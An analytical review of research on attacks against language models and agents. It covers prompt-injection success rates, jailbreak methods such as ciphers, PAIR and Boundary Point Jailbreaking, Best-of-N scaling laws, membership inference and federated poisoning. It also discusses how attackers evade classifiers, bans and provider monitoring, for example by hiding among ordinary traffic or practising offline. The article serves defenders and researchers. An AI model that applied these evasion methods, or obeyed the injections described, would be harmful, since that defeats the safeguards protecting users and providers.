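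Those agents finished at least 95% of the users' tasks in the second test, and evidently could carry out the harmful steps too. In the adapted WASP tasks, the agent could do what the user wanted without engaging with the injection, so the low WASP figures were due more to how the attack was built than to the agents' resistance to manipulation. Seip and colleagues also wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker swapped one detail that the agent needed, for example by recommending a malicious copy of a software package in a forum answer. The attack success rates were 43.6% and 38.5%. The Qwen figures in all three tests count a task as broken if the attack succeeded in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6-Luna had only one run per task.

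Stronger models did better. Seip and colleagues picked ten tasks they considered hard and ran them through Anthropic's standard interface with its safety filters on. Claude Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all ten and completed every user task, so its resistance was not due to incompetence. Claude Sonnet 5 failed two, in each case sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague from a similar email address. These results are encouraging, but ten tasks are a small sample, and nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 5.

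In a bigger test, adapting the attacks made them much more successful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested seven agents on web pages containing injections, most of which they had found on real websites. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. The team then let other models revise each injection for up to 64 attempts, using a record of the agent's actions. Success rates rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five.

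In these results, some resistance also remained after the attack improved. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, the adapted injections succeeded only 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. They succeeded much more often when the attacker only wanted to alter the agent's answer to the user. The two agents seem to be more careful about taking actions than about answering. Agents may also be safer when outsiders can't observe their reactions.

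Nikolić and colleagues and Seip and colleagues both built defences that hide untrusted text from the model that acts, and no attack in their tests got through. Rewording an injection would not help an attacker, because that model never sees it as long as the text is labelled correctly. When Nikolić and colleagues marked one untrusted part of the page as trusted, the attack success rate rose from zero to about 6%.

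### Jailbreaks that spoil the answer

Even a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals may produce useless instructions. This would be a comforting kind of failure, since the attacker would get an answer but no real help. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse the answers get. They define the tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

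tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on answers that got past the refusal, so the tax measures answer quality separately from whether the jailbreak worked. If a model normally gets 94% of questions right but only 8.5% when jailbroken, the tax is about 91% of its normal accuracy.

Bomb-making instructions are hard to check for accuracy, so the team made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse maths or biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded school maths problems to be about bombs and other alarming subjects.

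An attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, reduced the target's accuracy on maths by up to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku the largest loss was 26%. But other methods, including filling the prompt with many examples of forbidden questions and answers, reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Attackers who knew these results could choose one of those methods, so the loss of accuracy was not a dependable barrier even in 2025.

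The tax was about the same for the larger Llama models as for the smaller ones, which suggested that it might at least persist as models improved. A year later, Anthropic researchers found the opposite on their own models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort.

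The jailbreaks themselves help reconcile the two findings. Of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues used, 19 disguised the question with a cipher, for example by replacing letters with emoji or chess moves. A weak model can't decode the question, so it can't answer it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so the barrier to these attacks was the model's lack of ability. PAIR rewrites the question, which may lose or distort information that even a more capable model couldn't restore. That would be a flaw in the attack's design, and an attacker can avoid it by using a different attack. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

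The most worrying result is for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026. It adds a string of text that misleads the filters and leaves the question itself unchanged. With the string added, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost just 2% of its accuracy. On a separate set of 25 harmful biology prompts, the technique got past Anthropic's filters 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Strings that were better at fooling the filter did not make the answers worse, so defenders can't count on a stealthier attack yielding less useful answers.

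Jailbreaks still make models perform worse on some tasks. Performance fell more on questions that required more reasoning, and in an early trial with a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also failed against Anthropic's current filters, so the finding mainly concerns attacks that get through. All the models come from one company. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks worsening answers when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, since this protection was weakest on the model with the most dangerous knowledge.

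### A protective prompt against a newer attack

Sometimes a defence reduces the success of a strong attack, but it is unclear how much of the reduction will last. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, tested this with jailbreaks that run over several messages. A published attack called GALA had an average success rate of 0.896 against unprotected models. The rate fell to 0.608 when each model was given a system prompt listing the kinds of harm to refuse. The team's new attack, designed for protected models, raised it to 0.706.

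The new attack therefore regained about a third of what the prompt had taken away. Another published attack, X-Teaming, had already reached 0.672 on protected models, so anyone could have got about two-thirds of the gain by switching from one existing attack to another. A company that had tested its prompt only with GALA would have overestimated the benefit, though not by a huge amount. The choice of baseline also matters for prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an attack from an existing toolkit broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the team's own method broke 6 with only 25 queries to the target.

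The study doesn't give the new attack's success rate on unprotected models, so nobody can tell how much the protective prompt reduces it, and the reduction may be considerable. On GPT-5.5, the only proprietary model in the study, the prompt lowered GALA's success rate from 0.79 to 0.55 on one set of requests, while the new attack reached 0.61. Rahman and colleagues limit their conclusions to one such prompt, so the results don't show what would happen against a product that also has filters and monitoring. For a company that uses only a prompt, though, a success rate of 0.608 is too high to be reassuring.

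### Two attacks that have mostly stayed weak

Some attacks remain weak after researchers have tried hard to improve them. One is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to learn whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Success could reveal, for example, that a hospital had trained a model on a certain patient's notes. The basic idea is that a model predicts text from its training data more accurately than new text.

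Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several versions of this attack on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Most did barely better than guessing. The researchers suggested two reasons. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and use each text only about once, so any one text leaves little trace. New text also tends to share many phrases with the training data, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Some earlier attacks had looked better because the training texts and the new texts came from different periods, so differences related to date could be used to separate them.

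That left open whether the attacks were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The stronger method trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it. The attacker then compares how likely the target model's loss on that text is under each group:

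ratio = P(loss | trained with the text) / P(loss | trained without it)

A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data. The method needs far more computing power than the earlier attacks, because the attacker has to train every reference model from scratch. The team did this for models with up to a billion parameters.

The stronger attack worked better than chance, so weak design had been part of the earlier failure. But under practical conditions, if the attacker compared one random text from the training data with one random text from outside it, the attack would tell which was which less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the model could also reverse many of the attack's verdicts about individual texts.

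This is a better reason to relax than any of the cases above, because someone has now tried a much more powerful attack and explained most of what remains. Still, no built-in protection guarantees that attacks will fail. Duan and colleagues found that the attacks improve when a model sees its training data more times, so a company that repeatedly trains a model on a small set of customers' emails can't rely on these results. The results also don't show that every text is safe, because the average can look safe even if the model has memorised a few texts.

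The other example comes from federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server, which averages them. In an untargeted poisoning attack, someone who controls some of the phones sends harmful updates to make the model worse for everyone. Academic studies often assumed that the attacker controlled at least a fifth of the phones, which would be at least 20 million in a system with a hundred million users.

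Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a tenth of a percent or less was more realistic for systems in commercial use. At that level even their own improved attacks did little damage, provided the server used simple defences. One such defence limits the size of each update. If the server averages n updates, allows none to be larger than C, and m of them come from the attacker, the attacker can move the average by at most

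(m / n) × C

With one malicious phone among 1,000, that is a thousandth of C, compared with a fifth of C if the attacker controls 200. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it holds no matter how the attacker designs the updates. But it applies to each round separately, so the attacker can keep pushing in the same direction over many rounds.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) built an attack around that idea in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. The attack got past eight defences, and they concluded that federated learning systems are considerably less robust than people had thought. Their attacker creates fake participants in software instead of taking over real phones, and the fakes made up a much larger share of participants than Shejwalkar and colleagues had considered realistic. The two results are compatible. Operators have good reason to be relaxed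 about untargeted poisoning as long as they can keep fake phones out.

The reassurance also applies only to attackers who want to damage the model in general, which was the main focus of the 2022 results. An attacker who wants the model to make one particular mistake needs to change much less.

### Why the cases give no base rate

Most of the attacks described here were at least partly revived, but this doesn't mean that most failed attacks will be, because successful revivals are more likely to be published. A researcher who spends three months trying to revive an attack without success usually has no paper to publish, so nobody else hears about the attempt.

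Suppose that 100 attacks fail in realistic tests and 20 of them later return. If researchers publish 80% of the comebacks but only 5% of the continued failures, readers will see 16 comebacks and four failures. They would conclude that four in five failed attacks return, when the true figure is one in five. Secrecy can also make comebacks look rarer than they are, since criminals don't publish working attacks and companies often don't disclose breaches.

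## How fast does success grow with more attempts?

A company can measure on its own system how much an attacker gains by trying again, though it can't learn from published cases how many failed attacks will return. A red team might make ten attempts at each goal, while an attacker with a script can make thousands. If results after ten attempts predict results after a thousand, the company can learn nearly as much from the smaller test.

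ASR@N, the share of requests an attack breaks within N attempts each, cannot fall as N grows, because one success is enough. How fast it rises depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose an attack works in 4.8% of single attempts. If every request has the same 4.8% chance, 100 attempts at each will break about 99% of them. If the attack always works on 4.8% of requests and never on the others, 100 attempts at each will still break only 4.8%. A team that tries each request once can't distinguish the two cases.

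*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example, an attack on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model protected by two defences. One was SAGE, an instruction that makes the model judge whether a request is harmful before answering it. The other was a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests. The attack disguised each of 100 requests as code for the model to complete, and the team made 100 attempts at each.

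Of the 10,000 attempts against each defence, 23 succeeded against SAGE and 444 against the classifier, about 19 times as many. But the 23 successes were spread over 12 requests and the 444 over only 10, so an attacker who needs one success per request would have done about equally well against either defence.

### The SABER law

The simplest way to repeat an attack is Best-of-N sampling. The attacker makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambling or capitalizing some letters, and keeps sending new versions until the model gives a harmful answer or N attempts have failed. The attempts don't build on each other, so the method takes little skill and no knowledge of the model. Hughes and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and found that success rose smoothly as N grew.

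*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for the shape of that curve and a method, SABER, for predicting it. The paper assumes that every attempt at a given request has the same chance θ of success, and that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The average chance is α/(α+β). For a given average, a smaller α means that more requests have a chance very close to zero.

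A request with chance θ survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that are still unbroken:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For whole numbers, Γ(n) is (n − 1)!. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives the SABER law:

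ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

The remaining bracket is a constant, so α alone sets the speed of growth. Ten times as many attempts divide the share of unbroken requests by about 10^α. (Feng and colleagues describe the effect of α the wrong way round in one passage, but their formula is clear.)

An attack with α = 0.2 and β = 4 succeeds in 4.8% of single attempts, as does one with α = 1 and β = 20, because 0.2/4.2 = 1/21. The table compares these two attacks using the exact formula, and also includes the two extreme cases from above.

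| Attempts per request | Same chance for every request | α = 1, β = 20 | α = 0.2, β = 4 | Always or never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 39% | 33% | 23% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 83% | 49% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 98% | 68% | 4.8% |

The two attacks diverge because of the hardest requests. With α = 1, only about 2% of requests have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking in a single attempt, compared with about 35% with α = 0.2. To break 95% of the requests, an attacker would need about 380 attempts per request with α = 1 and more than 11 million with α = 0.2.

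### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automatic judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they estimated α from 100 attempts per request. Starting from the measured ASR@100, they assumed that the share of requests still unbroken would be multiplied by (100/1,000)^α between the hundredth and thousandth attempts.

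SABER's predictions of ASR@1000, the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points. If 100 attempts on a request all fail, this method assumes the request can never be broken. In one case, random changes to the text broke 92.6% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts. SABER had predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

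An average error of under two points is impressive, but all three attacks worked well and neither model had an extra defence. Even in the least successful combination, the attack had succeeded on 72% of requests by the thousandth attempt. Nine of the 12 predictions were also too low, so a defender who relied on them would have slightly underestimated the risk. The worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true figure was 88.6%.

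SABER also needs some successes. If a red team never succeeds, as with the 300 emails, the best-fitting curve is a flat line at zero, however many attempts the attacker makes. The company then has only the upper bound from the rule of three, which doesn't show how difficulty varies between goals. This seriously limits SABER's use for interpreting failed attacks, because it works best on systems already known to be weak.

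### The budget can decide which attack looks dangerous

Success grows at different speeds for different attacks, so the one that leads after a few attempts may fall behind later. Feng and colleagues saw this on GPT-4.1-mini, where random text changes did worse than a trained attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods under equal budgets, measured in calls to the target model, which every outside attacker has to make and anyone can count. It tested Best-of-N and TAP on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 harmful requests. In TAP, an attacking model drafts several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and refines the others. After five calls per request, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

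A company that tested with five calls would have concluded that clever rewriting was the bigger problem, while one that tested with 100 might have concluded that random noise was. Each would be right for the number of calls it tested. The realistic number depends mainly on how many failed attempts the provider allows before it blocks an account.

The ranking also changed from model to model. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had a much higher success rate than TAP on both of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (92.0% vs. 58.0% on one and 71.0% vs. 22.5% on the other), but a much lower one on GPT-4o (54.5% vs. 85.0%). A curve measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the curve for another.

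Counting only calls to the target leaves out some of the work, though. TAP also makes many calls to the attacker's own model, while Best-of-N makes none. He, Wen and colleagues counted the two kinds of calls separately and found that no method driven by an attacking model kept both counts low.

### Why sending the same prompt again can work

Repetition helps an attacker only if something changes between attempts. Zhang and colleagues learned this from a mistake in their own work. They tried each request a hundred times with an identical coded prompt and the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, set to zero. Each stored answer looked normal, but the hundred attempts were effectively one attempt repeated. They reran everything with the temperature at 1, and they recommend that testers report what share of the answers were distinct.

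The mistake also led Zhang and colleagues to run the coded attack at both temperatures and count how many of the 100 requests it succeeded on at least once in 100 attempts. SelfDefend, a third defence, uses a separate model with its temperature fixed at zero to decide whether a request is harmful.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 1 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0 | Gemma-2-9B, temperature 1 | Gemma-2-9B, temperature 0 |
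|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 83 | 97 | 74 |
| SAGE | 59 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| SelfDefend | 21 | 13 | 21 | 17 |

Most of SAGE's weakness disappeared when the target model's output was no longer random. Under SAGE, the model judges the request and writes the answer in the same response, so when sampling is random, every new attempt gives the attacker another chance at a favourable judgement. SelfDefend's verdict doesn't depend on the target model's temperature, and its results changed much less.

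If a classifier always gives the same prompt the same verdict, an attacker has to vary the prompt to get past it. The team sent 100 scrambled versions of each of 100 requests to Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier, and at least one version got through for 53 requests. When the team instead sent one coded version of each request 100 times, only 14 requests got through. But the scrambled prompts that got through were less useful, and the scrambled attack broke only 16 requests, compared with 13 for the coded attack.

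A defender can therefore slow the growth of ASR@N by moving the decision to a separate model that gives the same verdict each time, even if the filter gets no better at recognising attacks. Zhang and colleagues recommend this design but did not measure how much delay it would add or how often it would refuse harmless requests.

### Requests that never broke

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict what would happen beyond 100 attempts. In their main tests, which used a slightly different version of the coded prompt and had SAGE defending each model, the attack had by then succeeded on 67 of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 22 to Qwen2.5-7B and 15 to Gemma-2-9B.

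The SABER law implies that every request eventually breaks, because N^(−α) shrinks towards zero. Because so many requests had survived, the team assumed that some would never break and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest. The fitted curve was too low even for the data it was fitted to. At 100 attempts, it predicted 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%, where the team had measured 67%, 22% and 15%. At 1,000 attempts, it predicted 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, still below the rates measured at 100.

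They concluded that a single Beta distribution could not describe a mix of requests that broke nearly every time and requests that broke very rarely, and they drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. This shows that a reasonable-looking model can fail badly on a defended system. It doesn't refute SABER's own method, which fits the distribution differently and starts from the measured ASR@100, so its estimate always matches the measurement at 100 attempts.

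Predicting the effect of more attempts is hard mainly because of the requests that have not yet broken. Suppose each of the 33 requests that did not break on Llama has a one in a thousand chance of breaking per attempt. A hundred attempts would probably break about three of them, and 10,000 would break them all. If the chance is zero, 10,000 attempts would break none. Results from 100 attempts fit either possibility, or a mixture of the two.

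Predictions are also least stable where the defence is strongest. When the team repeated the Gemma test with a different random seed, the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8, even though the success rate per attempt barely changed. There were only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, so the number of different requests they broke depended largely on luck.

### A growth rate that keeps rising

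Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, objected to the SABER law on different grounds. Under the law, the exponent α is fixed, so the share of unbroken prompts falls at a steady rate. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful prompts and measured the exponent at each stage. It rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Making ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the remaining prompts unbroken at an exponent of 0.1, but 1% at an exponent of 2.

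Biroli's explanation is that SABER's Beta distribution includes too many extremely hard prompts. In the alternative model, each prompt's barrier is the negative logarithm of its average chance of breaking, and the barriers follow a bell curve. Very high barriers are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the attack breaks the remaining prompts faster and faster.

This is an argument against a fixed exponent, but Biroli still thinks small tests can predict large ones. The full statistical model has five parameters. They describe how safe the language model is by default, how much random changes to a prompt help the attacker, how much each of these varies between prompts, and how the two are related. Biroli fitted it to results from at most 100 changes per prompt and predicted the surviving share for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of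 about 1.2. SABER's Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

A second dispute is about very large budgets. Halder and colleagues had reported that the surviving share eventually starts to fall exponentially, which is faster than any power law. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once an attack has broken all the easier prompts, the curve describes only the hardest one. That prompt survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is its chance of breaking in one attempt, so the curve falls exponentially. Across random subsets of the 400 prompts, the exponential fall began later when the subset was larger, which supports Biroli's view. A sudden drop at the end of a curve therefore probably comes from the size of the test set rather than from the model.

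Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most tests added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an outsider attacking a commercial system can't do. Changing characters in the text, however, gave curves with the same structure. Biroli's model of how success grows with attempts also doesn't cover attacks that learn from earlier failures.

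Scoring errors also add up as attempts increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, after 1,000 attempts it will have recorded a false success for about 63% of requests. Biroli's main judge was much worse. In a blind check on one model, a human agreed with only 14% of the answers it had flagged as harmful. When Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter scoring, the five-parameter model still predicted better than SABER, but up to 43 of the 400 prompts now had no successful attack in 10,000 attempts. When Zhang and colleagues counted only requests that produced at least one answer with usable specifics, the numbers of broken requests fell from 67, 22 and 15 to 24, 8 and 1.

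These disagreements matter less to a defender because the simple methods mostly underestimate how often attacks will succeed. SABER's predictions were more often too low than too high, Zhang and colleagues' curve was too low on all three models, and a fixed exponent taken from early attempts would be too low if Biroli is right. An extrapolated curve can therefore give a company good reason to worry, but a prediction that success will level off is much weaker evidence that the company is safe.

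### Repeated attempts against agents

Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, but the gap between one attempt and many matters just as much for agents. Developers have started to report both single-attempt and multi-attempt results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, an open-weight model built for coding and agent work.

Reflection AI first used a fixed injection, a message that poses as the user and asks the agent to do something else before its task. It succeeded in 3.1% of 949 attacked episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. A short instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in the content it reads cut these rates to 0.3% and 0%.

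Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan, a security firm, to attack Beam with an automated system called Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. The prompt injection tests used 85 scenarios based on recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade still found a working injection in most scenarios. It succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios involving biological and chemical weapons.

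Shade's test differs from the fixed-injection test in more than the number of attempts. Shade tries many strategies across its 200 attempts instead of repeating one injection, so the SABER law doesn't apply to them. Gray Swan also ran its tests outside Reflection AI's agent software, so they don't measure the effect of the protective instruction in that software. Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so the attacker may have been less effective against Beam than it could have been.

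The company with the email agent can use the success rate per attempt to estimate how much damage a large number of careless injections would do. The share of scenarios ever broken better indicates what a persistent attacker could achieve against one customer. A defence can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as Beam did on prompt injection.

### A new method starts a new curve

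All these curves describe what happens when an attacker keeps using one method. They don't describe what happens when the attacker changes to another.

The results of He, Wen and colleagues include an extreme example. On one of the gpt-oss models, a method called Rainbow Teaming failed on all 200 requests with 100 calls for each, for 20,000 failures in a row. Any curve fitted to that record would be flat. On the same model and requests, another published method, ReNeLLM, succeeded 97% of the time with an average of about seven calls. It uses a language model to rewrite the request and place it inside another task.

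The 97% may be too high, because a safety classifier scored the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that such a classifier often labels answers harmful when they only repeat a disguised request. But even if half of ReNeLLM's successes were false positives, the contrast with 20,000 failures would remain.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) found a similar range on gpt-oss-120b with 50 requests. Human-written jailbreak prompts succeeded on 8% of them. An older method that leads up to the request over several messages reached 56%, and the paper's method, which searches for invented conversations that make the request seem natural, reached 90%. The search probably involved more attempts than using the fixed prompts, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

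A new attack can be built entirely from existing ones. SAGE's designers had reported that the defense stopped 99% of attacks on average, and Zhang and colleagues found that it held up well on Llama-3.1-8B against each of the two attacks they started with. Random text changes broke 3 of 100 requests in 100 attempts, and the coded prompt worked in 4.7% of single attempts. But sending the coded prompt 100 times broke 67 of the 100 requests. A company that had tested only the two original attacks could reasonably have relaxed without discovering this.

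## Do attackers adapt in practice, and can they do so unnoticed?

A researcher can fail 20,000 times against a model and then change methods without consequences. On a commercial service, each failure may alert the provider, which can slow down or close the account, or fix the weakness before the attacker finds it. Bans and query limits are therefore defences, although most tests of AI systems leave them out.

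### A cheap attack that set off many alarms

The most useful evidence on this comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack from February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack beat Anthropic's classifier for biological misuse with 660,000 queries, for about $330, and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 with 800,000 queries, for about $210. The only feedback the attack used from each query was whether the classifier had flagged it.

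People who think defenders should never relax can cite this automated attack as a warning. In Anthropic's public challenge, people spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier version of the classifier and found only one universal jailbreak. Anthropic confirmed that the automated attack would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its reward programme. The finished attack also worked on questions not used in the search. One person could therefore run the search, which sets off many alarms, and pass the finished attack to others, who would set off far fewer.

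People who expect attackers' limits to protect a system can cite the same paper. The attack took months to develop, and the classifiers flagged many of its queries. The accounts used were exempt from bans, and Davies and colleagues expect that an ordinary account would have been closed for repeated flags. They also point out that Anthropic designed its classifier to resist less skilled attackers with less money and time.

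The $330 covers only the queries. At an assumed $200 an hour, one expert working full time for three months would add nearly $100,000. The study shows that the classifiers can't reliably recognise attacks. Defenders who rely on bans need to know whether an outsider could have finished the search before the provider intervened, but the study didn't test this.

To illustrate how much bans could add to the price, suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, the provider closes an account after 100 flags, and each account costs $10 to set up. The attacker would go through 3,300 accounts at a total cost of $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch the search to 660 days on one account, though an attacker with 660 accounts could still finish in a day.

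Hiding among ordinary users is another option. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests, so a provider can't ban everybody who gets a flag. If the attack produces F flags and ordinary users have a share r of their requests flagged, an attacker who wants to look ordinary must send about

F / r

queries in total, most of them harmless. With 330,000 flags and r = 0.1%, that is 330 million queries. At the study's average price of 0.05 cents each, they would cost $165,000. If the classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests, the price drops to $16,500. A classifier that raises many false alarms therefore makes it cheaper to hide.

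Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring large batches of queries together, since no single query in such a search looks very different from an ordinary failed jailbreak. A provider could, for example, look for thousands of near-identical requests from different accounts. It would have to spot them quickly. Davies and colleagues date the OpenAI classifier they attacked to 6 and 7 November 2025. If the whole search took place on those two days, it averaged nearly five queries a second, and a provider that reviewed its flags once a week would have been too late to stop it.

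Bans also work less well on people who don't use their own accounts. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has found attackers using illegal resellers of access to AI models. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, describes intruders who broke into servers running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, and stole login details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Banning a stolen account locks out the customer who owns it and does little to hinder the attacker.

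Bans are even weaker for the company with the email agent. An attacker can plant a prompt injection from a new, free email address, without the provider account needed for a jailbreak. The company's protection is that a stranger who sends an email can't normally see how the agent reacts, but an attacker can get around that by practising first.

### Practising where the defender can't see

An attacker could sign up for the email agent, send injections to their own inbox and watch what happens. The company can catch this by noticing a new customer who receives little except injections. If the attacker practises on a similar agent on their own computer instead, the company sees nothing until the real attack.

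Practice helps only if the attack still works on the real target, which researchers call transfer. If each practised attack works there with independent probability t, the attacker needs on average 1/t attempts that the defender could notice. At t = 84%, that is about 1.2 attempts, whereas searching for an attack on the provider's own system takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often such attacks transfer between web agents. The team built web pages with pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again. The button led to a fake login page, a page asking for permissions or a malicious download. An automated attacker used feedback from the defence to rewrite each pop-up, for up to ten rounds, until an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B,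 a small open model, did what the attacker wanted. The team then showed the selected pages, unchanged, to agents built on two other open models with the same defences. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker succeeded, averaged over the defences.

| What the agent sees | Qwen3-VL-8B (practice) | Gemma-4-12B-it | Muse-Glimmer-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and a list of clickable elements | 96.6% | 84.1% | 94.7% |
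| Screenshots only | 98.3% | 92.2% | 83.9% |

These rates are very high, but practice may not be the reason. The team's original, unadapted pop-ups had already worked on the undefended Qwen agents in 89.3% and 92.0% of runs, and most of the defences hardly lowered those rates. The other two agents may click on almost any ordinary-looking pop-up.

A better test of transfer would use a defence that worked against the original pages. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious patterns in screenshots, had cut the attack's success rate to 15.9% on agents that see the clickable elements as well as the screenshot, and rewriting the pop-ups raised it to 80.6%. Testing those rewritten pages on other agents would be more informative than averaging across all the defences, because most of the defences did nothing. The attackers also knew which defence they faced, and the agents worked on mock websites.

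Attacks prepared on one system have done much worse on another. In the study of commercial cars and altered traffic signs, only two of the 30 combinations worked, although the same stickers had usually fooled the research models. Google DeepMind's injections for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which the company had trained to resist them. At 18%, an attacker would need to try five or six different injections on average to succeed once. Repeating one that failed might not help, since in the car study each sticker either always worked or never did.

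Alarms during an attacker's search are most useful when only the defender has a copy of the defence. This is true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and the Institute's team had to send its queries to the deployed versions. A company that builds its email agent from an open model and a published detector can't expect the same warning, because an attacker can download both and practise on their own computer. A private filter would help, though not for long if customers can test it on their own accounts.

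### Moving on to the next weak point

Attackers who fail may look for an easier way to get the same thing instead of improving the attack. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore modelled this in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009).

In one model, a system has several weak points, and each costs the attacker a different amount to exploit. The attacker uses the cheapest one, provided it costs less than the attack brings in. The defender takes the loss, learns where the attacker got in and can pay to fix that weak point. The attacker then moves to the next cheapest, until every remaining weak point would cost more to exploit than the attack would bring in. Because the defender knows the order only roughly beforehand, money spent early may go on weak points that nobody would have attacked.

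Because of this, it can be rational to wait. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the email agent has ten possible weak points, and fixing each costs $30,000. Attackers would find only three of them worth exploiting, but the company doesn't know which three. Fixing all ten in advance costs $300,000. If each attack does $20,000 of damage before the company fixes the weak point, waiting costs 3 × ($20,000 + $30,000), or $150,000. If there are n weak points, of which attackers would use m, and each costs c to fix, waiting is cheaper as long as the loss L from each attack satisfies

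L < c × (n − m) / m

Here the limit is $70,000. Better information changes the answer, because a company that knew which three weak points mattered could fix them in advance for $90,000. In practice, a defender may do best to fix the most likely ones early and wait on the rest.

The argument for waiting depends on the defender being able to recover from the loss. Each attack must do limited damage, and the company must notice it, work out how it happened and survive to make the repair. If an injection forwards private mail unnoticed for four months at $20,000 a month, the loss is $80,000 and waiting is no longer the cheaper choice. Some losses don't fit the formula. A company can't make leaked mail private again, and nobody should wait for an attack to find out which jailbreak gives useful help with a weapon.

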